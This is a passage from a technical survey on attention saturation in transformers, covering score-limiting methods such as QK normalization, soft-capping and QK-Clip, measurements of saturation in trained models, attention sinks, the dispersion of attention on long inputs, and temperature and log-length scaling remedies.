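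The method mainly limits how fast scores can grow. Under Adam, the spectral norm of an update to a square matrix can grow with the square root of its width or faster, so attention in wide models can sharpen quickly. The update to the single number $\gamma$ doesn't depend on the width. Across eight training settings on ImageNet, the ordinary vision transformer diverged in seven, while the reparameterized one trained in all eight. Its attention entropy still fell steadily throughout training, but without sudden drops.

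A fixed limit on the spectral norm reduced accuracy much more. When Zhai and colleagues removed $\gamma$, accuracy on ImageNet was 69.8 per cent, compared with 82.2 per cent for the full method. The limit applied to all linear layers and the training recipes differed, so the drop may not be due to attention.

### Query-key normalization

Query-key normalization acts on the vectors instead of the matrices. The model first computes each query and key as usual, then rescales it to length $\sqrt{d_k}$, and often multiplies it by a learned gain. Let $G$ be the product of the query gain and the key gain. The score is then

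$$z_{ij} = G\sqrt{d_k}\,\cos\varphi_{ij},$$

where $\varphi_{ij}$ is the angle between the query and the key. The cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the score spread is at most $2G\sqrt{d_k}$.

With $d_k=128$ and no gains ($G=1$), the largest possible spread is 22.6, well above the 12.9 needed with 4,000 keys. But this spread requires keys that point opposite to the query. If the other keys are at right angles to the query, the best key leads by only 11.3 and gets a weight of 0.95. With $d_k=64$, the lead is 8 and the weight is 0.43. Increasing $G$ to 2 doubles this lead to 16 and raises the weight to 0.9996, so even a modest gain can remove the practical limit on sharpness.

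### Soft-capping

Soft-capping passes each score through a smooth function that levels off at a chosen value $C$:

$$\tilde z = C\tanh(z/C).$$

Scores much smaller than $C$ hardly change, and no score can exceed $C$. Google's Gemma 2 (2024) used $C=50$ for its attention scores, which turns scores of 60 and 55 into 41.7 and 40.0. The gap shrinks from 5 to 1.7, and the larger score's softmax weight within the pair falls from 0.993 to 0.84.

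The cap almost removes differences between scores far above it. Scores of 200 and 150 become 49.97 and 49.75, which gives the two positions weights of 0.55 and 0.45. If the original scores keep growing, the head approaches an equal average over all positions with positive scores. For example, as the scores (2, 2, 1, 0) are scaled up, the weights approach (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0), apart from a remainder of order $e^{-50}$. Without the cap, they would approach the saturated weights (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0). The cap also weakens the gradient, multiplying it by 0.0013 at a score of 200.

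### Clipping with Muon

Score growth became a concern again with the Muon optimizer. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes cases where the largest score grows steadily during training, often almost linearly, and leads to overly peaked attention and sudden jumps in the gradient. Moonshot AI trained its language model Kimi K2 (2025) with a version of Muon that includes QK-Clip, a method that clips the query and key weights.

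After each optimizer step, the method checks each head's largest score $S$ on the current batch. It changes only the heads where $S$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, multiplying both their query and key weights by $\sqrt{\tau/S}$. For example, with $\tau=100$ and $S=400$, both sets of weights are halved and the scores fall to a quarter of their previous values.

The ceiling is approximate, because a different batch can produce a higher score. The method also checks only the largest score, so very negative scores can make the spread greater than $\tau$. A row with a high maximum need not be sharp, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Clipping at Kimi K2's threshold of 100 prevents extreme scores but still easily allows nearly one-hot attention.

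Clipping can also improve fine-tuning. In *Muon-RT*, Das, Verma and Mishra (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version of Muon without momentum. Adding QK-Clip raised accuracy from 69.0 to 71.0 per cent on science questions and from 69.1 to 73.2 per cent on tool use.

Clipping doesn't always prevent divergence. *Musec* (2026) reports that a medium-sized GPT model trained with Muon at a learning rate of 0.5 diverged with or without QK-Clip. Limiting the spectral norm of the optimizer's momentum prevented the divergence.

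### What the ceilings mean for saturation

The methods differ in what happens when the query and key parameters of a head, including any gains, all grow by a factor $c$.

| Method | Ceiling on a score | Effect of growth by $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Scores grow like $c^2$ |
| Spectral reparameterization | Rises with the learned $\gamma_Q\gamma_K$ | Scores grow like $c^2$ |
| Query-key normalization with gains | $G\sqrt{d_k}$, with $G$ learned | Scores grow like $c^2$ |
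| Query-key normalization without gains | $\sqrt{d_k}$ | Scores stay the same |
| Soft-capping | $C$ | Positions with positive scores approach a tie |
| QK-Clip | About $\tau$ on the current batch | The next clipping step undoes growth beyond $\tau$ |

Several open models use one of these limits. Gemma 3 (2025) replaced Gemma 2's soft cap with query-key normalization, which Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 (2024) also use. Kimi K2 uses clipping, and OPEN-1B normalizes queries and keys without gains. Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish such details, so it isn't known how common these limits are in those models.

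In models that normalize queries and keys, the upper limit on attention scores can rise only if the normalization's learned gains grow, so the overall parameter norm is a poor indicator of saturation.

A cap on attention scores can still allow nearly saturated attention. If one token scores 50 and 4,000 others score zero, the others together receive less than $10^{-17}$ of the weight. Most of these limits rule out infinite scores, but a head can attend sharply with moderate ones.

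## How saturated trained models are

To test how saturated trained models are, Merrill and colleagues multiplied all of a model's parameters by 1,000 and measured how much its token vectors changed direction. They tested the base versions of T5, BERT, RoBERTa (which is built like BERT but was trained longer) and XLNet (which learns to predict words in varying orders). The inputs were 100 sentences from the Brown corpus, a collection of American English texts. For each layer, they averaged the cosine similarity between the original and rescaled models' vectors, then repeated this for randomly initialized models.

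In the final layer, the similarity was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet and 0.65 for RoBERTa, although RoBERTa reached 0.94 one layer earlier. BERT had the lowest similarity of the four. Every model type had a higher similarity after pretraining than at random initialization, where it was near 0 for all but T5, which was above 0. The small language models trained on Wikitext-2 and the Penn Treebank reached 1.00.

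Merrill and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa is more saturated than BERT because it was trained longer. Training time can't explain why the small models reached the highest similarity, since they made only five passes over small text collections. The paper lists the small models' size, initialization, optimizer and training objective as possible reasons. Similarity also doesn't follow model quality. On the Penn Treebank, the two small models had perplexities of 26 and 96, and both reached a similarity of 1.00.

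### What the similarity measures

Rescaling makes the attention scores about $10^{12}$ times larger, so the rescaled model closely approximates the saturated one. But the cosine similarity compares whole token vectors, and attention contributes only part of each. If two vectors share a component of length 3, and each also has a component of length 1 at right angles to everything else, their cosine similarity is 0.9. Two vectors can therefore have a similarity this high even if the parts that depend on attention have nothing in common. In many trained transformers, the token vectors have a few very large coordinates, which could act as the shared component.

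A low similarity is just as hard to interpret, because rescaling changes more than attention. BERT and RoBERTa add a constant, called a bias, after each matrix multiplication. Multiplying all parameters by 1,000 multiplies the product of a matrix and a token vector by a million but the bias by only 1,000, so the bias has almost no effect. T5 has no biases, but it normalizes the input to each sublayer, so rescaling nearly removes the original word embeddings from its token vectors. BERT's lower similarity may come from its biases as well as from softer attention.

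Merrill and colleagues also multiplied the weights of randomly initialized transformers by a range of constants. As the constant grew, each transformer's similarity to its saturated version quickly approached 1. Large weights are therefore enough to produce saturation, even without training.

### Counting the positions a head attends to

Merrill and colleagues rescaled the Penn Treebank models and counted how many positions each head attended to, averaged over 200 sentences. Most heads attended to either about 1 position or about 41. The models read 83 positions with causal masking, so 42 positions are visible on average, and a head that attends to about 41 attends to almost all of them. They interpret the two groups as heads that select and heads that average, the two basic abilities of saturated attention. The model with the better perplexity also had a few heads in between.

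These counts describe the rescaled models, where even a tiny difference between scores breaks a tie. Standard 32-bit numbers are accurate to about seven digits, so rounding errors alone would break a tie between two positions unless their keys were identical. A trained head that averages over positions because their scores are close is therefore counted as selecting one position.

It is less clear how any head could still attend to 41 positions. A head whose query matrix is zero gives positions exactly equal weight, and Merrill and colleagues point out in their later paper on threshold circuits that uniform attention is numerically stable. But training rarely makes a matrix exactly zero. Identical token vectors at every position would also produce ties, but then the values would be identical too, so the head could not use their average to count how often each word occurred.

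The counting rule could also be responsible, because the paper gives no threshold for when a head attends to a position. Padding may have contributed as well. Penn Treebank sentences average a little over 20 words, so most of the 83 positions were probably padding tokens. The counts show that rescaling divides the heads into two groups, but they don't establish that the trained models contain heads that average evenly.

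### Score spreads in Gemma

A more direct measurement uses the trained model's scores without rescaling them. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, recorded the score spread of each head in Gemma 2B and 7B, two open decoders from Google, on a source-code file of about 4,000 tokens. The earlier formula for $s_{\max}$ converts each spread into the largest weight a single token can have.

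| Head | Spread | Largest possible weight on one of 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, smallest spread | 2.28 | 0.24% |
| Gemma 2B, mean | 5.69 | 6.9% |
| Gemma 2B, largest spread | 14.78 | 99.8% |
| Gemma 7B, smallest spread | 0.09 | 0.027% |
| Gemma 7B, mean | 5.82 | 7.8% |
| Gemma 7B, largest spread | 32.74 | almost 100% |

A head with the mean spread is therefore far from selecting one token. Putting half the weight on one token takes a spread of at least 8.3. The standard deviation of the spread was 2.05 for the 2B model and 2.61 for the 7B model, so if the spreads roughly follow a normal distribution, about one head in ten in the 2B model and one in six in the 7B model could reach that threshold. These shares are upper limits, because the spread ignores the tokens that score between the extremes. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) relates the temperature at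 which soft attention can simulate hard attention to the gap between the highest score and the others, and a head can have a large spread but a small gap.

At the other extreme, a spread of 0.09 means the highest weight in a row is at most 9 per cent above the lowest. If that value comes from a long row, the head averages almost evenly over the text.

The percentages depend on how Veličković and colleagues scaled the scores. Their formula omits the usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, which is 16 in Gemma. If they measured undivided scores, dividing by 16 would reduce the largest spread in Gemma 7B to 2.0, and no head could be sharp on a long text.

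Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) found in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* that, on texts of 256 tokens, 9.5 per cent of Gemma 7B's heads put at least 40 per cent of their attention on the current token. With a spread of 2.0, a head could put at most about 11 per cent of its attention there. The published values must therefore already include the division, unless spreads were much larger on those texts.

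It is also unclear how Veličković and colleagues combined the rows of a head. If they averaged over all rows, the result would understate the spread at the end of the file, because early rows have fewer keys and usually smaller spreads.

Veličković and colleagues suggest that the spreads stay moderate because noisy labels keep the parameters from growing without limit, and because the gradient that would lower the scores of irrelevant tokens may vanish once attention is sharp enough.

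The small weights in Gemma do not necessarily contradict the high similarities in T5 and XLNet, because the texts differ greatly in length. Sentences in the Brown corpus average about 20 words. In a sentence of 25 tokens, a spread of 5.69 allows a weight of up to 92 per cent on one token.

### Attention sinks

A head that concentrates on one token need not be retrieving anything, because the token may be an attention sink. In decoders, the sink is usually the first position, which often holds a beginning-of-text marker. Súkeník and colleagues count a head as a sink if it puts at least 40 per cent of its attention on this position. In Llama 3.1-8B, heads that put at least 40 per cent on the current token make up 0.6 per cent of all heads but more than 10 per cent of non-sink heads. These figures imply that more than 94 per cent of all heads are sinks.

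This share may not apply to other models or longer texts. In a text of 4,000 tokens, putting 40 per cent of the weight on one token requires a spread of at least 7.9, which is more than the mean spread in either Gemma model.

The first position typically has a value vector close to zero, so a head with its attention sink there adds almost nothing to the token vector. The sink therefore works as an off switch for the head, as in Ran-Milo's task.

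Súkeník and colleagues prove for a broader class of tasks that, under certain conditions, this is the only way to make a head output zero. Suppose that the first position has a value of zero and that all the other value vectors lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin. Any weight on those other vectors moves the output to that side of the plane, so the head can output zero only by giving the first position all its weight.

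The geometry of trained models makes it easy for attention sinks to form. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 7B, the first position's vector never had a positive cosine with any other token's vector, while the other tokens' vectors tend to point in similar directions. A head that scores tokens by the negative of their similarity will therefore tend to score the first position highest, whatever the text.

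A head can also stop communication between tokens by making each token attend only to itself, but this usually needs larger parameters than a sink. Weight decay on the query and key matrices penalizes the sum of the singular values of the combined query-key matrix. In a simplified case where the $n$ token vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, a score lead of $\kappa$ requires a sum of $\kappa\sqrt n$ for the sink and $\kappa n$ for the self-attending pattern. With 257 positions, the second sum is 16 times as large. However, a token that attends to itself also receives an update, which can be useful, so the pattern that needs the smallest parameters depends on the task. Súkeník and colleagues found the self-attending pattern in 6 per cent of the heads of GPT-2 medium.

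Switching heads off may also help keep token vectors distinct. When Súkeník and colleagues replaced the attention of trained models with uniform attention, the attention layers' output vectors became much more similar to each other. This happened in LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral-7B.

Sinks complicate every measure of saturation that uses attention weights alone. For example, a head might put 90 per cent of its attention on a sink whose value vector is zero and spread the rest evenly over 100 other tokens. Its entropy is 0.79 nats, about the same as for even attention over two positions, so it looks nearly saturated. But its output is one tenth of the average of the 100 tokens' value vectors, because attention is uniform over the tokens that contribute to the output.

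Full saturation would put all of this head's attention weight on the sink, so its output would fall to zero and the average would be lost. But the output was already small, so the token vector might hardly change direction, and the cosine test would still give a high similarity.

### Keeping only the highest-scoring keys

Another approach is to restrict attention in a pretrained model and see whether the model still works. In several experiments, each row of the attention matrix keeps only the $k$ keys with the highest scores, and softmax divides the attention among them.

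*HSR-Enhanced Sparse Attention Acceleration* (2024) did this with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo 12B and Phi 3.5 Mini on a collection of essays. Perplexity rose significantly only with fewer than 16 keys. In *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025), scores on standard benchmarks levelled off with fewer than 10 keys, for models of different sizes, with and without instruction training. When the models wrote longer answers, keeping 2 per cent of the context preserved 95 per cent of their performance. In a test that hides one fact in a million-token text, 10 keys were enough to find it every time.

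Some contexts need more keys. According to *Kascade* (2025), the top 256 tokens hold 95 per cent of the attention in almost all layers and heads. With only the top 2.5 per cent of keys, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered questions that require several pieces of evidence as accurately as it did with all of them.

These results are compatible with the Gemma spreads. With a spread of 5.69 over 4,000 tokens, no token can have more than 7 per cent of the weight, but the top 256 together can have up to 95 per cent. Attention can be sparse without being saturated, because the dozens or hundreds of tokens that remain have unequal weights. The sink is usually among them, so part of the 95 per cent may have no effect.

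When very few keys remain, the choice of keys also matters. *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* (2026) ranked 24 positions by how much each one alone affected the model's output, then compared the top of this ranking with the best possible set of the same size. For sets of two or three, the best set reduced the deviation from the original output by at least 10 per cent relative to the top-ranked set in 107 of 120 cases in SmolLM2, 118 in Qwen and 49 in Gemma. Heads in these models often combine tokens whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, and a rule that selects the single most important token would miss such combinations.

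### One key, random keys or fixed attention

The closest test of hard attention is to keep only one key. *Learning Hard Retrieval Decoder Attention for Transformers* (2020) took an English–German translation model with ordinary training and restricted each attention head in its decoder to a single token. The paper concludes that the decoder doesn't need to attend to many tokens, but that training with hard attention is important for closing the remaining gap in translation quality. Hard attention in the encoder significantly reduced translation quality. A layer with hard attention can draw on at most as many tokens as it has heads, which may be too few to represent a word in its context.

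*AxFormer* (2020), a method for making language models smaller and faster, tests hard attention one layer at a time and keeps it only where it lowers the validation loss. Using hard attention in every layer reduced accuracy, especially because of its effect in the deeper layers. A possible reason, according to Veličković and colleagues, is that a trained head sometimes gives the highest score to the wrong token. Hard attention then drops the right token entirely, whereas soft attention would still give it some weight.

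If heads average over many tokens, a random sample of keys should work almost as well as the full set. A head that depends on one particular token would usually lose that token when keys are sampled. Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues (2026), in *Token Sample Complexity of Attention*, tested this on BigBird-RoBERTa, an encoder for long texts, after fine-tuning it to sort scientific papers into 11 categories. Accuracy was 86.4 per cent with all keys and 84.5 per cent with a random 25 per cent of the keys for each query. Doubling the sample added only 0.7 points.

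The errors shrank more slowly than the error of an average over $n$ random samples, which falls like $n^{-1/2}$. The error in the model's output scores fell like $n^{-0.37}$, and other measures of error fell at rates between $n^{-0.27}$ and $n^{-0.46}$.

Bohbot and colleagues trace the slower decline to sharper attention. They define the *attention horizon* $H$ as the largest score that a query and a key can have when both tokens are of typical size for the data. For Gaussian tokens, they predict that the error falls like $n^{-\beta}$ with

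$$\beta = \frac{1}{2(1+H^2)}.$$

At $H=0$, attention is uniform and $\beta=1/2$. At $H=1$, $\beta=1/4$, so halving the error takes 16 times as many keys, compared with 4 times as many at $H=0$. In the classification test, documents with larger horizons also needed more keys to recover the original accuracy. The encoder's heads therefore seem to average unevenly over many tokens.

Accuracy on a single task is a weak test of attention, though. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) replaced the attention matrices of pretrained encoders with fixed matrices that do not depend on the input. Accuracy fell only moderately on tasks such as text classification, but it fell more on predicting masked words, which most of these models were trained to do. If a model still does a task fairly well when its attention ignores the input, its success with a few keys or with random keys is weak evidence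 of how sharp the original attention was.

### Where saturation fits

Evidence on how saturation varies across layers is mixed. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) found the same pattern of attention entropy on 11 tasks in three open language models. Entropy fell sharply in the early layers, rose and fell again in the middle, then rose once more before a final decline. *Kascade* keeps full attention in the first layer and restricts it only in later ones. Attention therefore seems broadest at the start of the network, but attention sinks may cause part of the later fall in entropy.

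In T5 and XLNet, similarity to the saturated model increased with depth, whereas in *AxFormer*'s experiments hard attention was most harmful in deeper layers. Both results can be correct. Token vectors accumulate contributions from every layer, so later vectors can keep their direction even if rescaling changes the attention of the layer that just acted on them. The same change could still affect the final answer in a model whose later layers do not tolerate it.

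How sharp attention becomes depends on the length of the training sequences as well as on how long training lasts. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that training on longer sequences led to sparser attention and lower entropy. This held at every test length, including 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens.

Some recent models are designed to have sparse attention. *A Preliminary Study on the Promises and Challenges* (2025) describes one, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, in which a separate component called the Lightning Indexer selects a set of keys that all the heads in a layer share. All other keys get a weight of exactly zero. These zeros come from the model's design, not from a bias of gradient descent, and attention among the selected keys is still soft.

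Saturation is a reasonable approximation for heads that pick out one token and for heads that are switched off, especially on short inputs. It fits small language models better than BERT, and a translation model's decoder better than its encoder. It poorly approximates heads that spread unequal weight over dozens or hundreds of tokens, which seem to be common in large decoders on long texts. It can also misrepresent heads that average. The scores of the flattest head in Gemma 7B are close but probably not equal, so its saturated version would select a single token.

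## Loss of sharpness on longer inputs

A head that is nearly saturated on texts of the training length can average over many positions on a longer text, because every additional key adds a positive term to the softmax denominator. Veličković and colleagues call this *dispersion* and prove that standard transformers cannot avoid it on long enough inputs.

### The dispersion lemma

Suppose that all scores in a row lie between two constants $m$ and $M$, however many keys there are, and let $\delta = M-m$. Softmax with temperature $\theta$ divides the scores by $\theta$ before it exponentiates them, and ordinary attention has $\theta=1$. The numerator for position $k$ is at most $e^{M/\theta}$, while each of the $n$ terms in the denominator is at least $e^{m/\theta}$. Dividing the first by $n$ times the second gives an upper bound on the weight, and exchanging $m$ and $M$ gives a lower bound:

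$$\frac1n e^{-\delta/\theta} \;\le\; s_k \;\le\; \frac1n e^{\delta/\theta}.$$

Since $\delta$ and $\theta$ are fixed, every attention weight, even that of the highest-scoring key, shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, up to constant factors.

For example, suppose all the keys tie except one, which scores higher by a fixed gap. That key's weight is then as follows.

| Score gap | $n=16$ | $n=1{,}000$ | $n=100{,}000$ |
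|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.0015 |
| 8 | 0.995 | 0.75 | 0.029 |
| 12 | 0.9999 | 0.994 | 0.62 |

With a gap of 8, the head looks saturated among 16 keys, but among 100,000 keys it gives 97 per cent of its attention to the wrong ones. Saturated attention would give the top key a weight of 1 in all nine cases. Attention saturates when scores grow at a fixed length but disperses when length grows at fixed scores, so the order of the limits matters.

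### What the theorem assumes

Veličković and colleagues extend the lemma to whole transformers with a finite vocabulary. For any $\varepsilon>0$, there is a length beyond which every attention weight in every head that attends to the whole input is below $\varepsilon$. The proof shows that queries and keys, and therefore their dot products, stay within fixed limits at every layer, whatever the input length. A finite set of token vectors is bounded, and continuous feedforward layers map bounded sets to bounded sets. Attention outputs a weighted average of values, so its output is bounded too.

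The finite vocabulary matters only because it bounds the scores. Tran, Xue and colleagues (2026) prove the same result in *SEMA* for any bounded inputs and any attention rule that applies a continuous positive function to each score and then normalizes, so replacing the exponential with another such function doesn't prevent dispersion. Unbounded scores can prevent it. For example, if the $j$-th key scores $-2\ln j$, the first key keeps at least $6/\pi^2$, or about 61 per cent, of the weight at any length. A penalty that keeps growing with distance could produce such scores.

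The theorem also assumes a fixed temperature and a growing number of keys. Tran and colleagues point out that a head's attention doesn't disperse if it attends only to a fixed window of keys, but such a head cannot retrieve anything outside the window.

The length at which dispersion becomes certain varies widely between heads. All weights are below $\varepsilon$ once $n > e^{\delta/\theta}/\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, this length is about 30,000 tokens at the mean score spread in Gemma 2B and about 260 million at the largest. These spreads come from a single file, and other texts could produce larger ones. In practice, the theorem is informative about typical heads but hardly limits the sharpest ones.

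### When dispersion causes errors

When a set contains an item a once and a smaller item b many times, the attention weight on a can be too small for the computer's number format to represent. The head then gives the same output as it would for a set containing only b's. Veličković and colleagues conclude that a model asked for the largest item must then get one of the two sets wrong.

Before that point, a small weight can be enough for a correct answer. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) constructs a transformer that decides whether a bit string starts with a 1. Only the first position has a nonzero value, so the other positions dilute its contribution without adding anything misleading. The construction was always right on strings of up to 1,000 bits, but its confidence fell with length. With a score gap of 8, the probability of the correct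 answer falls from 0.62 at $n=16$ to 0.504 at $n=100{,}000$.

Layer normalization can restore the confidence by scaling the weak signal back up, but it does so fully only without the small constant that software adds to avoid division by zero. Training a transformer on this task is also less reliable than setting its weights by hand. The models that Chiang and Cholak trained could have difficulty generalizing from shorter to longer strings.

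### Finding the maximum of a larger set

Veličković and colleagues studied dispersion in a trained model with a single attention head between small feedforward networks. The model receives a set of items, each with a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten classes, and must output the class of the highest-priority item. It was trained on sets of 5 to 16 items.

With 16 items, the head attended sharply to the right one, and accuracy averaged 98.6 per cent over ten runs. As the sets grew, attention spread out and accuracy fell to 81.3 per cent with 256 items, 53.8 per cent with 1,024 and 12.4 per cent with 16,384, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

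Larger sets are harder because they have more competitors and because the competitors' priorities are closer together. The expected difference between the two highest of $n$ random priorities is $1/(n+1)$, which is 0.06 for 16 items and 0.00006 for 16,384. A head whose scores rise smoothly with priority will therefore score many items almost equally in a large set. This makes the experiment a harder case than the table above, in which the gap stays fixed.

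Veličković and colleagues also asked Gemma 2B for the largest number in a list, and the attention entropy of the heads in its first block rose as the list grew. This is weaker evidence, because a head that always attends uniformly over $n$ tokens has entropy $\ln n$, which also rises with length. Early layers also tend to have broad attention, so the heads that find the maximum may be in other layers.

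### Zero and adaptive temperature

Setting the temperature to zero after training gives hard attention, which puts all its weight on the item with the highest score. Hard attention cannot disperse, but it can lower accuracy when that item is the wrong one. Veličković and colleagues link this risk to the large query and key matrices that sharp attention needs, because large weights make overfitting more likely. In the one-head model, the spread of scores grew during training despite a penalty on large weights, and so did the limit that these matrices place on it.

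Suppose the right item scores 4.9, a wrong one scores 5.0, and 98 others score 0. At a temperature of 1, the right item gets 35 per cent of the weight. Lowering the temperature to 0.59 raises its share to 45 per cent by taking weight from the 98 others. At 0.1 its share falls to 27 per cent, and at zero it gets no weight. Some sharpening therefore helps the later layers find the right item, but too much takes away the right item's weight.

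*Adaptive temperature* aims for this middle ground. The method computes a row's attention entropy $H$ at the normal temperature and, if $H$ exceeds 0.5, recomputes the weights with

$$\theta = \frac{1}{-1.791+4.917H-2.3H^2+0.481H^3-0.037H^4},$$

provided that this lowers the temperature. Veličković and colleagues fitted the formula to cases in which the maximum did not have the highest score, using the temperature that gave it the most weight.

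Without retraining, the method raised accuracy on the maximum task by at most 3.9 percentage points, from 53.8 to 57.7 per cent with 1,024 items. With 16,384 items, accuracy rose only from 12.4 to 14.0 per cent. The formula never multiplies the scores by more than about 2.4, so the lemma still applies. With the published coefficients, the method also does not sharpen the most dispersed rows, because the correction disappears above an entropy of about 5.9, equivalent to even attention over about 380 positions.

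Veličković and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B to carry out 30 algorithms, such as sorting, on inputs written as text. Using adaptive temperature during both fine-tuning and testing, so that the model could adapt to it, improved results on nearly all the algorithms. Using it only at test time did not work well, because the formula is designed to focus attention on a single token, and the numbers in these tasks often span several.

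### Scaling scores with the logarithm of the length

The score gap that a head needs for a given sharpness grows like $\ln n$, so multiplying the scores by $\ln n$ can offset the growing number of keys. Chiang and Cholak introduced this remedy for their first-bit task. If the first position scores $c$ and the others score 0, the scaling changes its weight from $e^c/(e^c+n-1)$ to

$$\frac{n^c}{n^c+n-1},$$

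which approaches 1 for any $c>1$. In machine translation, the scaling helped when Chiang and Cholak trained on short sentences and tested on long ones, but not when the lengths matched.

In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) tested whether a language model would learn such a factor by itself. He gave a 162-million-parameter model a separate trainable multiplier for each number of visible keys, from 1 to 1,024. After training, the multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve.

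His *scalable softmax* multiplies the scores by $r\ln n$, where each head learns its own $r$. If the highest score leads the next by more than $1/r$, its weight approaches 1 as the input grows. If all the scores differ by less than $1/r$, the highest weight approaches 0. Depending on the scores, a head can select one token or spread its attention for inputs of any length.

Nakanishi trained models on 419 billion tokens in sequences of 1,024. Scalable softmax lowered the training loss by about 0.008 compared with ordinary softmax. It also kept the test loss lower on texts up to about 10 times the training length, and the model using it could still retrieve hidden facts reasonably well at that length. Before testing on longer texts, he changed a setting of the models' position encoding without retraining them. The change also harmed the ordinary softmax model on short texts, so dispersion may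 not explain all of that model's disadvantage on long ones.

Adding the scaling after training is less effective than training with it. Nakanishi set $r$ to 0.168, which makes the multiplier about 1 on average over the training lengths. But the multiplier is only 0.39 with 10 keys, so attention near the start of a text becomes flatter than it was during training, and the model did worse on short contexts. Switching to scalable softmax for the last 25,000 of 200,000 training steps gave results much closer to those from using it throughout.

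Methods for extending a model's context face the same problem at the start of the text. *Extending LLMs' Context Window with 100 Samples* (2024) warns that multiplying attention scores by a constant, as YaRN does, may stretch them too much at early positions. The paper instead uses a multiplier that leaves scores unchanged within the original context length and grows with position beyond it.

The largest measured gains come from tests that hide one fact in a long text. *SWAN-GPT* (2025) describes a model trained on sequences of about 1,000 tokens. Scaling the attention scores at test time raised its retrieval score from 0.171 to 0.957 at 8,000 tokens and from 0.005 to 0.907 at 16,000. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), a constant multiplier of 1.5 improved retrieval on long texts, and a logarithmic one improved it further. These tests reward attention to a few tokens, so they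 don't show whether scaling helps heads that need to average over many.

### How much scaling is enough

The logarithm is the right rate when the gap between the top key and its competitors stays fixed. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, also find this rate in a simplified model of how token vectors interact. In that model, weaker scaling makes all tokens collapse to a single direction, while stronger scaling turns attention into the identity, so tokens no longer exchange information. They say this result justifies the scaling in YaRN and in Alibaba's Qwen models.

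*A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the right rate for increasing the score multiplier with input length $n$ depends on how many other scores lie close to the highest one. Earlier proposals of $(\ln n)^{1/2}$, $\ln n$ and $(\ln n)^2$ correspond to different distributions of the gaps between the highest score and the others. For example, if the scores are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, attention begins to concentrate at a multiplier of about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, because the highest scores move away from the rest as $n$ grows.

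*Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) assumes normally distributed scores and multiplies them by a factor whose square grows like the logarithm of distance. It also subtracts a term that grows like the logarithm of distance. This makes the scores unbounded, so the dispersion theorem, which assumes bounded scores, no longer applies. Models with this attention generalized to at least 16 times their training length without further training.

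The maximum task needs much stronger scaling. If scores rise linearly with priority, the gap between the top two scores shrinks like $1/n$, so the multiplier has to grow in proportion to $n$, not just logarithmically, to keep the head sharp.

A multiplier can depend on the query instead of the length. *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a model that makes predictions from tables, describes an earlier method in which a small network computes a temperature for each query.

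### Attention that concentrates under distribution shift

Inputs unlike the training data can also make attention sharper. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained 12-layer transformers to infer a function from examples in the input and apply it to a new number, the query. They measured the effective number of examples used as $1/\sum_j s_j^2$, where $s_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$. This equals $n$ when attention is uniform over $n$ positions and 1 when it is all on one position. In a model trained on linear functions with inputs between −1 and 1, it fell to about 1.8 in the first layer when queries ranged from −9 to 9.

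This is consistent with the dispersion theorem because the number of keys stays the same while the scores change. Naim and colleagues show that, in a simplified layer without normalization, a query $x$ gives a context number $x_j$ a score proportional to $x\,x_j$, so tripling the query triples every score difference. The trained models normalize their token vectors, but the gap between the two highest scores still grew as the queries moved out of the training range.

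Flattening the attention did not restore performance. Naim and colleagues divided the scores by a temperature, either after training or throughout it, and tested the models on linear functions with larger coefficients than those used in training. The table gives the mean squared error.

| Model | Coefficients up to 1 (as in training) | Up to 5 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.000009 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
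| Temperature 2 after training | 0.0002 | 4.20 | 29.99 |
| Temperature 20 after training | 0.15 | 7.33 | 37.32 |
| Nearly uniform attention after training | 0.27 | 8.93 | 40.75 |
| Higher temperature throughout training | 0.000007 | 4.81 | 30.41 |
| Network without attention | 0.00007 | 7.77 | 41.92 |

Always answering zero would give an error of about 44 in the last column, while ordinary least squares solves all these problems exactly. The network without attention, which averages a representation of the examples, also fails, so sharp attention can't be the only cause. Naim and colleagues measured concentration with larger queries, but the flattening tests changed the coefficients and kept the queries in the training range, so they don't directly check that concentration.

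## What a saturated transformer can compute

Saturated attention follows a discrete rule, so researchers can prove which problems a saturated transformer can solve on inputs of every length. In these proofs, a problem is a *formal language*, a set of strings that the model must accept while rejecting all others. The proofs compare transformers with circuits because both perform a fixed number of parallel steps. A transformer uses the same number of layers regardless of the text's length.

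### Circuits with and without counting

A Boolean circuit passes input bits through logic gates and outputs a yes or a no. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit handles one input length, so recognizing a language requires a family of circuits, one for every length.

AC0 is the class of languages recognized by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of NOT gates, and AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. It includes the set of bit strings that contain two 1s in a row. For five bits, four AND gates check the neighbouring pairs and an OR gate combines the results. For 1,000 bits, the circuit has 999 AND gates, but its depth is still 2.

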